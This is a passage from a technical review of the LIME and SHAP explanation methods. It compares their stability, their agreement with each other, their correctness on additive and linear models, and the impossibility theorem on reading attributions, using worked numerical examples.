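Here e(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and the bars stand for Euclidean distance. If an input moves by 0.05 and its attributions move by 0.10, the ratio is 2. The estimate is the largest ratio a search finds near x. Lower values mean a more stable explanation. No single value is ideal for every application, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the measure only to compare methods.

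In an example with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. Adding noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed a network's predicted probability but did change the explanations, with LIME's among the most affected. The search for unstable explanations on the digit data tried only 40 nearby inputs for LIME and SHAP, compared with 200 for faster methods, so it may have missed worse cases.

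Sampling noise can inflate the measure when the explanation method is random. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.01, noise alone can produce a ratio of 10 for two inputs 0.001 apart. Measuring sensitivity to the input requires removing the noise or comparing the result with reruns on an unchanged input.

A high value can also be correct, because local accuracy requires SHAP's scores to change when the prediction jumps. With M features, a jump of size J changes them by at least J/√M. If the output of a four-feature model rises by 0.50 at a threshold, the explanations on either side must be at least 0.25 apart. For two applicants who are 0.01 apart on opposite sides of the threshold, the ratio is at least 25, and a lower value would mean that SHAP's explanation of at least one prediction was wrong.

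*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for C-LIME, a variant of LIME, the Lipschitz ratio of the explanations is at most the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the samples. A steeper model therefore allows larger changes in the explanation. Doubling the spread halves the limit, so a wider spread can make explanations more stable, but it also makes them less local.

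Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to understand what the model has learned about the world may prefer an explanation that is more stable than the model. A customer who asks why she was refused has needs closer to the developer's, because an explanation that smooths over a threshold could hide the reason.

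Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, compared explanations by rank correlation instead of distance. They moved each record slightly towards a typical record from a nearby cluster, to keep the altered records realistic, and kept only the altered records whose predicted class did not change. The robustness score is the average rank correlation between the original explanation and the explanations of the altered records. For each dataset, they compared LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT (a method specific to neural networks) on one neural network.

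| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

Random rankings would score about 0 on average, so SHAP's results on the first three datasets are very poor. They are hard to reconcile with Patel's experiment on the same census data, where two SHAP runs on the same person had a rank correlation of 0.997. The experiments used different models, and only Vascotto and colleagues changed the inputs. But Vascotto and colleagues do not say how many samples LIME and SHAP used, or how much the explanations varied for an unchanged input. The low scores could come largely from sampling noise, which DeepLIFT doesn't have. Reordering unimportant features also lowers rank correlation as much as reordering the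 most important ones.

The results give users of neural networks a reason to consider a method that doesn't rely on sampling, such as DeepLIFT. They don't show that DeepLIFT's explanations are more accurate, since a method can make the same mistake for every nearby input.

### Binning a numerical feature

Analysts often group ages or incomes into bands before giving them to a model. Patel tested how this affects explanations. After training the random forest on exact ages, Patel left it unchanged and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin. With three bins of equal width, for example, the model received an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41. Patel then compared the change in age's attribution with the change a rerun causes. A ratio above 1 in the table means binning had a larger effect than a typical rerun.

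| Bins for age | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

Binning changed SHAP's score for age more than a rerun did in all six cases, but it changed LIME's score more than a rerun did in only two. This is partly because LIME's scores varied more between reruns. Binning may still have affected LIME's score in the other four cases, but a user who compared one LIME run before binning with one after could not have distinguished the effect from noise.

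SHAP's larger response is not necessarily a fault. Every input that Kernel SHAP creates takes its age either from the person or from a background record, so rounding the ages before or after SHAP combines them gives the same inputs. Patel proved that SHAP's explanation with rounding is exactly its explanation of the original model for a person with a rounded age, compared with background records whose ages are also rounded. If the model treats a 20-year-old as 29, the explanation should change. SHAP's scores must also account for any change in the prediction, whereas LIME's constant term can absorb it.

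The scores changed mostly in size. The median rank correlation with the original explanation never fell below 0.979, and the median top-3 overlap stayed at 1. Standard checks of the model would have shown little, since the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But with three equal-width bins, 94% of people kept the same predicted class and still had a change in SHAP's age score larger than 95% of the changes between reruns.

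LIME's attributions can change even when R², its own measure of quality, stays nearly constant. The median R² was between 0.543 and 0.545 in every version of the experiment, including the one in which LIME's coefficient for age moved by more than three times the rerun noise. The experiment covers one feature, one dataset and one model, so the ratios of movement to rerun noise may be very different elsewhere.

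## Do LIME and SHAP agree with each other?

LIME and SHAP may give different reasons for the same prediction, even when each uses enough samples to produce repeatable results. In the best-known study of this problem, they agreed closely on images and much less on text. The two methods partly measure different things, so disagreement alone doesn't show that either explanation is wrong.

### What analysts count as disagreement

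Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). All of them used methods such as LIME and SHAP, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 of the 25 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. Interviews with 25 regular users can't establish how common disagreement is in general, though *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites the 84% figure as evidence that it is pervasive.

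Almost all the interviewees (24) said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. They instead compared the top features and the order and signs of those features. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. For example, LIME's top three features for a refused loan might be debt (0.30), income (0.20) and credit history (−0.10), while SHAP's might be debt (0.25), credit history (0.15) and income (0.10).

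| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (top-k overlap) | Features in both lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 |
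| Rank correlation | Order of all the chosen features | 0.5 |

### How far the two methods agree

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use the model's gradients (its slopes with respect to each feature). They tested the methods on two tables of data, and on a collection of news texts and a set of photographs. They published the journal version in 2024.

The tabular datasets were COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 defendants, and German Credit, with twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each dataset. For the neural network on COMPAS, the explanation methods agreed somewhat more on which five features mattered most than on their order. Agreement on the top five is easy to reach, because any two lists of five features out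 of seven share at least three, and random lists would share 71% on average. Ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. That count covers all six methods, so it doesn't measure agreement between LIME and SHAP specifically.

Agreement on exact positions fell as the lists grew longer. It was also lower on German Credit than on COMPAS, which Krishna and colleagues attribute to the larger number of features. Part of that gap comes from chance, since two random rankings would put the same feature in a given position one time in seven on COMPAS but one time in twenty on German Credit. The methods disagreed at least as much on the neural networks as on the logistic regressions, and roughly equally on the two types of tree model.

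For text, Krishna and colleagues explained a neural network that sorts news items by topic. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were 0.4 to 0.6 and Kernel SHAP's were 0.2 to 0.4, so the two are unlikely to have matched each other closely. Rank agreement on the top eleven words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure counts a word only if both methods rank it in the same position, so it can be low even when they choose mostly the same words. If one method puts a new word first and moves the rest down by one, the two lists still share ten of eleven words, but their rank agreement is zero. Krishna and colleagues did not allow for this when they read the scores as disagreement on over 90% of the top features.

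On 1,449 photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more closely. Their top-k overlap was 0.95, their rank correlation 0.90 and their signed rank agreement 0.82. Both methods scored the same patches, taken from maps outlining the objects in each photograph. Each photograph probably had few patches, and short lists are easier to match.

Sampling noise can't explain the results for COMPAS, where Kernel SHAP covered all 128 coalitions and LIME used 3,000 samples. It may have had more effect on the text results, where each method used only 500 altered versions of items averaging about 44 words. The researchers found that using more samples barely changed the scores, but they measured the change as a distance, which can stay small while the ranking changes.

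Few newer studies measure how well LIME and SHAP agree, and recent papers still cite the 2022 figures. The closest recent evidence is *φ-Table* (2025), which compares the features SHAP ranks highest with those with the largest coefficients in a linear surrogate. The two lists matched on some data but differed noticeably on the Air Quality and California Housing datasets. This result is consistent with the earlier findings but adds little to them, because the rankings are global and the surrogate is not LIME's.

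### Why they disagree

LIME and SHAP can rank features differently even for a linear model with independent features and unlimited samples. Suppose the model is 2x₁ + x₂, both features are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the prediction being explained is for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 2 | 1 |
| LIME, default version for tables | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Marginal SHAP | 2 | 4 |

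LIME's default version puts both values in the same bin and multiplies each slope by 3.33, as in the earlier four-bin example, so x₁, which has the steeper slope, ranks first. This ranking doesn't reflect that x₂ is further from its average than x₁ is. SHAP ranks x₂ first because x₂ accounts for more of the gap between this prediction, 6, and the average prediction, 0.

LIME and SHAP can also give a feature opposite signs, for a similar reason. If more debt always raises a model's estimate of risk, LIME's slope for debt is positive for every applicant. But an applicant with less debt than average gets a negative SHAP score for debt, because her debt puts her estimate below the average.

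The methods also weight altered inputs differently, which can make their explanations differ when features interact. Suppose a model scores how negative a review is, adding 0.6 if "not" and "good" both occur and 0.4 if "boring" occurs. For a review with all three words, SHAP splits the 0.6 equally, so "not" and "good" get 0.3 each and "boring" ranks first with 0.4. If LIME's kernel were so narrow that only the full review and the versions missing one word affected the fit, "not" and "good" would get 0.6 each, because removing either lowers the score by 0.6, and "boring" would rank last. If LIME weighted all versions equally, its coefficients would be the same as SHAP's.

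LIME and SHAP also differ in how they fill in absent features. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between explanations of the same kind to two choices, how to treat absent features and how to treat interactions. It adds that correlated features can cause disagreement even when the model has no interactions.

### Why no method wins everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight explanation methods as versions of one procedure, *local function approximation*. Each method looks for the simple model g that best imitates the complex model f around an input x₀:

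g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], over all g in G

Here ξ is a random change to the input, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood. E is the average over those changes. The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g and is zero throughout the neighbourhood only if they match there. In all eight methods, G is the set of linear models. Five of them show how the other choices vary:

| Method | Change to the input | What g has to match |
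|---|---|---|
| LIME | Sets random features to zero, with LIME's kernel | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Sets random features to zero, with the Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |

Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns models that no simple model g in G can match everywhere. Each g has a largest error across all inputs, and we let d be the smallest of these largest errors. Every g then has an error of at least d at some input, even if it fits almost perfectly near x₀. The explanation does badly in any neighbourhood that contains this input, which proves the theorem.

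For example, suppose f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 2, and the input is 0.5. The line x − 0.25 is within 0.01 of the curve from 0.4 to 0.6, but at x = 2 it gives 1.75 instead of 4. The line with the smallest maximum error over the whole range is 2x − 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5 but gives 0.5 instead of 0.25 at the input. The better slope for the feature is therefore 1 near the input and 2 over the whole range.

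The theorem only guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, and it may be one that no user would ask about. It also doesn't apply when f is linear, because d is then zero. So LIME and SHAP disagree over 2x₁ + x₂ for a different reason, which is that they turn the same slopes into different quantities.

LIME and Kernel SHAP agree on that example if both replace absent features with zero, as in this framework. Each then returns the slope times the feature's value, which is 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. This probably helps explain why Han and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar explanations of a neural network trained on life-expectancy data with 20 features. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad formed a separate group.

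Han and colleagues also tested how well each method identifies unimportant features, by altering the features it ranked lowest and measuring the change in the prediction. Which methods did best depended largely on the type of alteration. When the researchers set those features to zero, LIME and Kernel SHAP did best, and when they added noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did.

They recommend choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model were simple enough. LIME and Kernel SHAP pass this test for features that are present or absent, but fail it for continuous features. Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass for continuous features because they return a linear model's slopes. The rule is sensible for someone who wants slopes, but SHAP measures something else. Its score of 4 for x₂ is the correct value for how much x₂ contributed to the gap from the average, even though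 the slope is 1.

### Choosing one answer

Few practitioners seem to choose between explanations on such grounds. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry (their introduction gives 24). Each person compared five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS. According to the paper's appendix, the example for each pair was the defendant on whom the two methods' rankings agreed most. Even so, 68% of the answers were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree".

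When participants saw a disagreement, they favoured Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input, the least popular method, 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Intuition is a poor guide when the model is at fault. Someone relying on it would have rejected LIME's correct explanation that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

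Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 participants who had met disagreement in their own work, seven chose by arbitrary personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, and five had no way to decide. Together, these two groups gave 86% of the responses. The other two participants suggested measuring fidelity, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that choosing among such metrics raises a similar problem.

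Others see less need to resolve the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and *XALIGN* (2026) presents disagreement as a source of insight into the model. This view is persuasive for 2x₁ + x₂, where both sets of scores are exact and together reveal more than either alone, but less so when the scores are noisy. Patel found that two LIME runs on the same person also differ slightly, so a small difference between LIME and SHAP might be due only to sampling. Running each method twice would help distinguish sampling noise from real disagreement.

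A user who needs one answer must first decide which question to ask. If a refused applicant asks why others were approved, SHAP can address that by using accepted applicants as background data. If she asks what would happen with £1,000 less debt, the bank can enter the lower figure and run the model again, without LIME or SHAP. A lender that must send every customer a list of reasons should choose one method and its settings in advance.

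Averaging the two methods' scores is a poor compromise. In the linear example, the averages are 4.33 for x₁ and 3.67 for x₂, which are neither shares of the prediction nor differences between bins. Even when LIME and marginal SHAP agree, both can be wrong in the same way, because both evaluate the model on inputs unlike the real data.

### Proposals to reduce disagreement

One proposal, *consensus training*, tries to make a model's explanations agree by adding a penalty for disagreement between them to the usual training objective. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. *The Trade-Off Between Accuracy and Agreement in AI Models* reports that a higher λ increased pairwise rank agreement between LIME and SHAP in experiments on three datasets. Accuracy fell but stayed well above that of linear models, which was the researchers' standard for an acceptable loss. A bank might set a stricter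 standard, since even a small loss of accuracy means more misjudged loans.

The explanations could also agree on the wrong features. To check, the researchers doubled the number of features by adding random ones. *The Geek's Guide to ML Experimentation* reports that the random features did not appear systematically more often among the top five after consensus training. This rules out one way the training could make explanations worse. But consensus training produces a new model, so it can't help someone explain a decision an existing model has already made.

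*GRANITE* does not change the model but looks for regions of the data in which explanations agree. In the review example, one region could be all texts that contain "good". Within that region, the model just adds 0.6 for "not" and 0.4 for "boring", so SHAP and LIME give the same scores at any kernel width. The drawback is that "good" no longer gets a score, because every text in the region contains it, even though removing it would lower the output as much as removing "not". Smaller regions also contain fewer records for estimating each explanation.

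*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) explores a similar idea for models that summarise text, explaining a document in segments instead of all at once. Shorter segments have fewer words to rank, which would by itself increase agreement somewhat. The paper also describes AGREE, which combines several explainers and assigns confidence scores based on how well they align near the input. A combined explanation may be more faithful to the model, but its scores are no longer guaranteed, as SHAP's are, to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

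## Do the explanations describe the model correctly?

An explanation can be stable and agree with other methods but still be wrong. To check correctness directly, researchers test LIME and SHAP on models simple enough that the right scores are known. SHAP does well on these tests when the right score is defined as how far a feature moves the prediction from the average. It does much worse when people use its scores to infer what would happen if a feature changed.

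### Tests on additive models

Analysts who don't know the right scores often use a deletion test, in which they replace the highest-scored features with typical values and check that the prediction changes a lot. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* that if a feature already has a typical value, replacing it changes nothing, so it looks unimportant however much the model relies on it. They also found that the explanations that did best on deletion tests were not always the most accurate.

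An *additive* model provides a better basis for comparison because its output is a sum of separate effects, and each effect is a natural candidate for the correct score. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 random additive formulas with 2 to 1,024 features. Some formulas also contained interactions between two or three features. To make the scores comparable with the true effects, they multiplied LIME's coefficients by the feature values and added the average effects back to SHAP's scores. For interacting features, they compared the sum of the features' scores with the joint effect.

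The errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP was the most accurate. It also explained 91% of the formulas, compared with 39% for LIME. LIME usually failed because its altered inputs fell outside the range in which a formula was defined (a logarithm, for instance, has no real value for a negative number). Because LIME failed on the harder formulas, its average error appeared to fall as features were added.

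Carmichael and Scheirer then trained additive models on real data. The measure in the table is cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of scores are in the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated. For example, the lists (2, 1) and (1, 2) are 0.2 apart.

| Dataset | Model | LIME's error | SHAP's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Sum of smooth curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Sum of small neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
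| COMPAS | Sum of smooth curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Sum of small neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| HELOC | Sum of smooth curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| HELOC | Sum of small neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Additive image network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP's tiny errors are less impressive than they look, because exact SHAP would pass this test with or without interactions. In a model without interactions, a feature's exact marginal SHAP score is its effect minus the average of that effect, so adding the average back recovers the effect. If two features interact only with each other, their Shapley values add up to their joint effect minus its average, and the test compares only this sum. The errors that grew with the number of features and interactions therefore come from approximation, such as sampling the coalitions or summarising the background with k-means,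 and not from the Shapley values themselves.

The *shapr* package, which estimates conditional scores, did substantially worse than Kernel SHAP when the formulas contained interactions. The features in these formulas were independent, so the marginal and conditional scores should have been identical, and the difference again points to estimation error.

The test can also count a correct LIME slope as a large error. Suppose a model adds x² to its output and x is 2, so the true effect is 4. A perfect local surrogate has a slope of 4 at that point, but the test multiplies the slope by the value and gets 8. LIME's poor results on the smooth curves therefore show that its coefficients are not contributions, but they don't show that its slopes are wrong.

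Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a "nuanced 'no'". They argue that a method that does poorly on additive models can't be expected to do well on ordinary neural networks, which have more interactions. This is a fair warning about approximation error, but they didn't test how SHAP divides an interaction among the features involved, and there may be no single right way to do that. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) showed in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* that different methods represent the non-additive parts of a model differently.

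### Linear models on 40 datasets

Rahnama and colleagues used even simpler models but more data. They trained linear regressions on 20 tables, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers on another 20. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so its log odds, like those of logistic regression, are a sum with one term per feature. The researchers had LIME and Kernel SHAP explain the log odds of both classifiers and took each term as the correct score. For linear and logistic regression, the correct score is the feature's weight times its value. They measured accuracy by the rank correlation between the explanation's scores and the correct ones.

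LIME and SHAP did well on linear regression and badly on both classifiers. The table also gives separate averages, calculated from the published results, for classification datasets with and without categorical features.

| Model | Datasets | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | All 20 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression | All 20 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Logistic regression | 6 without categorical features | 0.84 | 0.68 |
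| Logistic regression | 14 with categorical features | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Naive Bayes | All 20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Naive Bayes | 6 without categorical features | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 with categorical features | −0.06 | 0.11 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that both methods pass this basic check for linear regression but often fail it for the classifiers. Categorical features seem to contribute a lot to the difference, and the researchers found that accuracy fell as the number of categorical features rose. The form of the model can't explain the difference, since the log odds of a logistic regression are a weighted sum, just like the output of a linear regression.

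Part of the problem may be the choice of correct score. Rahnama and colleagues rescaled the numerical features to average zero but turned each category into a separate feature with the value 0 or 1. Suppose "rents" has a weight of 2, 40% of applicants rent, and this applicant doesn't. Multiplying weight by value gives a correct score of 0. SHAP gives 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8, because not renting puts her below the average. LIME's default version compares applicants who don't rent with those who do, and gives −2. All three numbers accurately describe the same model, but with many categories, such differences can scramble the ranking of features.

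Other results also suggest caution about the low scores. For linear regression, the average cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) was only 0.05 for LIME and 0.08 for SHAP, which is odd because their rankings were nearly right. One possible reason is that the researchers took the absolute values of the explainers' scores before comparing them. If the correct scores kept their signs, a method that correctly gave a feature a large negative score would be rated as less accurate for it.

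On two of the datasets, accuracy also fell sharply when LIME and SHAP used 7,000 samples instead of 5,000. More samples should bring both methods closer to the scores they are designed to estimate, so the reference used to judge accuracy probably measures something other than those scores.

A much larger comparison, *A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences*, covers 304 datasets. It reports that the approximations LIME and SHAP use are efficient when there are many features but lack local precision.

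### The impossibility theorem

Someone who reads an explanation often wants to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP's scores can be no better than guessing for this purpose. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output on the background data. This is SHAP's local accuracy.
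- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model. The functions themselves can be curved.

Together, these properties determine the feature scores for any model that adds up separate effects. Feature j's score must be fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ, so it depends on the model's behaviour across the whole background, including values far from the input.

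A negative SHAP attribution does not mean that increasing the feature would lower the output. For example, if the model is f(x) = x² and the background values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is 0.333. At x = 0.1 the output is 0.01, so the attribution is 0.01 − 0.333 = −0.323. Yet raising x to 0.2 raises the output to 0.04.

Other models show that no cleverer reading of the score would help:

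| Model | Output as x rises from 0.1 | Attribution at x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | Rises | −0.323 |
| −3.23x | Falls | −0.323 |
| x² between −0.3 and 0.3, then falling with a slope of 1 on both sides | Rises at first, exactly as for x² | 0.183 |

The top two models have the same score, but their outputs move in opposite directions. The third equals x² everywhere near the input, yet its score has the opposite sign.

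To state the theorem, imagine a user who sees only the scores and must decide whether raising a feature raises the output. *Specificity* is the user's chance of correctly accepting that the output rises, for the rising model on which the user does worst. *Sensitivity* is the chance of correctly rejecting it, for the worst case among the models whose output falls. A perfect rule would score 1 on both, and a coin toss scores 0.5 on both. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any rule based on the scores,

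specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The same limit applies to guessing. A user who always accepts gets a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and no rule can make the two add up to more than 1. The result also holds for other questions, such as whether the model responds to a feature at all.

The theorem assumes that some of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that behave in any way the user wants to test near the input and follow straight lines further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

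The proof generalises the table. It uses two models, one whose output rises near the input and one whose output falls there. Outside the neighbourhood, each model follows a straight line, with its slope chosen so that the model's average output gives the feature a score of exactly 0. Because the scores are the same, any rule based on them rejects the claim with the same probability, h, for both models. Specificity is then at most 1 − h and sensitivity at most h, so their sum is at most 1.

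Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for marginal SHAP. They expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to any particular value. A method that uses only the model's behavior very close to the input can do better, and the gradient always gives the right answer for small enough changes to the input.

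LIME isn't always that local, though. With its default four bins, it puts x = 0.1 in the bin from 0 to 0.5. The average of x² is about 0.08 in that bin and 0.42 in the others, so LIME's coefficient is about −0.33. This is almost the same as SHAP's score and would mislead a reader in the same way.

### SHAP and LIME on trained networks

Networks trained on real data could still be easier to explain than the models in the theorem's proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on five tables of data, including credit approvals and wine, and three collections of images. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test examples for each. One task was to tell from a feature's score whether the output is higher, on average, after raising the feature or after lowering it. The other was to tell whether the model is unusually sensitive to the feature. The changes were up to 10%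 of the feature's range.

SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but they also failed in many cases. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

LIME's successes may not carry over to its usual settings. Bilodeau and colleagues drew LIME's samples from a narrow range around the input and gave it the unbinned features, so it worked much like a gradient. The image task was also unusually hard, because it was about single pixels while the SHAP software hid pixels in groups.

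SHAP scores were also poorly suited to predicting whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The researchers predicted an increase if the feature's score exceeded a threshold, and they tried 40 thresholds. But the sign of a SHAP score also depends on whether the feature is above or below its average. In a linear model, a reader who knows the average could recover the slope by dividing the score by the feature's distance from that average. The experiment therefore tests a common way of reading SHAP scores rather than the most a skilled reader could learn from them. For rich models, however, the theorem applies to every way of reading them.

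### Is SHAP wrong, or are its readers?

SHAP's score of −0.323 for x² is correct as a contribution relative to the average, because the output at x = 0.1 is 0.323 below the average. SHAP's supporters can fairly say that the score was never defined to predict the effect of changing the input. On this view, the theorem shows only that people misuse the scores.

People often misread SHAP scores as showing how a model's output would change if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. This doesn't follow. For the model x², the score is 0 at x = 0.577, where the output equals its average but is rising steeply. If a bank tells a refused applicant that her income lowered her score, she will probably assume that a higher income would help. Neither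 the definition of SHAP nor its axioms support that inference.

Another defence is that specificity and sensitivity describe the worst model in the class. A bank has one particular model, and training may never produce anything like the pairs in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues reply with an average-case result for a family of models too simple for the main theorem. They show that SHAP's score has the wrong sign, opposite to the slope's, at least a quarter of the time. One example is ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The slope is 2a − 1. If the background values average 0 and their squares average 0.5, SHAP's score is 0.5a − 1. The two have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2, which happens in 29% of draws.

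An error rate of 29% is much better than a coin toss, so the average case is better than the theorem alone suggests. Users can learn a lot about the effect of changes from SHAP's scores if the model is nearly linear and they know the averages. With a large neural network, they have no guarantee of this, and the experiments give little reason for optimism.

### Other definitions of a relevant feature

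Another criticism uses a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is an irreducible explanation if their values guarantee the prediction whatever the values of the other features, and would stop doing so if any feature were removed from the set. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set, and otherwise *irrelevant*. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a nonzero score.

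For example, suppose a lender charges a fee of £1 on every loan with a guarantor. On other loans, it charges new customers £4 and existing customers nothing. The four types of loan are equally common. An existing customer with a guarantor pays £1, and having a guarantor is enough to ensure that fee. Being an existing customer is irrelevant, because it doesn't ensure the fee on its own and adds nothing once there is a guarantor.

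| Coalition | Average fee |
|---|---|
| None | £1.50 |
| Guarantor | £1.00 |
| Existing customer | £0.50 |
| Both | £1.00 |

The guarantor lowers the average fee by £0.50 when added first and raises it by £0.50 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0. Being an existing customer lowers the average fee by £1 when added first and changes nothing when added second, so its value is −£0.50, and SHAP attributes the whole reduction to this irrelevant feature.

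*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can also outrank a relevant one in Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all true or false. The paper warns that such scores can mislead decision makers about the causes of a prediction. It doesn't establish how common functions with these problems are, so a bank can't use the proof to estimate how likely its own model is to be affected.

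SHAP's supporters can again reply that the scores measure something else. In the example, the customer pays £0.50 less than average, and knowing only that she is an existing customer does lower the expected fee. Logical relevance is also flawed, because it doesn't distinguish a feature that almost guarantees the prediction from one that has no effect. But the guarantor's score of 0 is hard to defend to this customer, because it hides two opposite effects and she would have paid nothing without the guarantor.

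*Explainable AI needs formalization* applies a different standard, under which a feature should be given importance only if it is statistically associated with the predicted outcome. It criticises LIME and both marginal and conditional SHAP for giving importance to *suppressor variables*, which have no such association. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus unrelated background noise, and another records only the noise. The best model for predicting the signal subtracts the second reading from the first. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the readings are 3 and 2, and the output is 1. When both readings average zero, marginal SHAP gives the first a score of 3 and the second a score of −2.

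The second sensor's score correctly describes the model, because the model does subtract that sensor's reading. An explanation that left the sensor out would misrepresent how the model works. But the sensor by itself carries no information about the signal, so a scientist would be wrong to treat its score as evidence of a link between the two.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. They show how many runs this takes for the question of whether a feature has any effect nearby. If the output changes by at most L for each unit of the feature, then n random trials within a distance δ of the input will detect a change of size ε with probability

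1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report an effect that doesn't exist. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each trial has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five trials have a 92% chance. For comparison, each SHAP explanation of a table in their experiments combined 100 background records with 500 coalitions, which can take 50,000 model outputs.

The number of runs needed rises quickly if several features may have to change together. With the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten features jointly for an effect takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90% sensitivity. Users who query the model directly also have to choose which features to test. SHAP scores can help them decide where to start, but a score near zero is not a reason to skip a feature. In the fee example, SHAP gives the guarantor a score of zero, yet one run without the guarantor would show the fee falling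 from £1 to nothing.

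## Do equally accurate models get the same explanation?

Equally accurate models often get different explanations. If a bank retrains its model, or picks another that predicts about equally well, SHAP may give an applicant different main reasons for the same prediction. This can happen even without sampling error in SHAP, because the two models may use the features differently.

### Models that predict alike but use different features

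Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, define the Rashomon set, the models that predict about equally well, as

R(H, ε) = {h in H : average error of h on the data ≤ ε}

where H is a family of models, such as all random forests, and ε is the largest error the analyst will accept. The set is empty if ε is too low, and it grows as ε rises.

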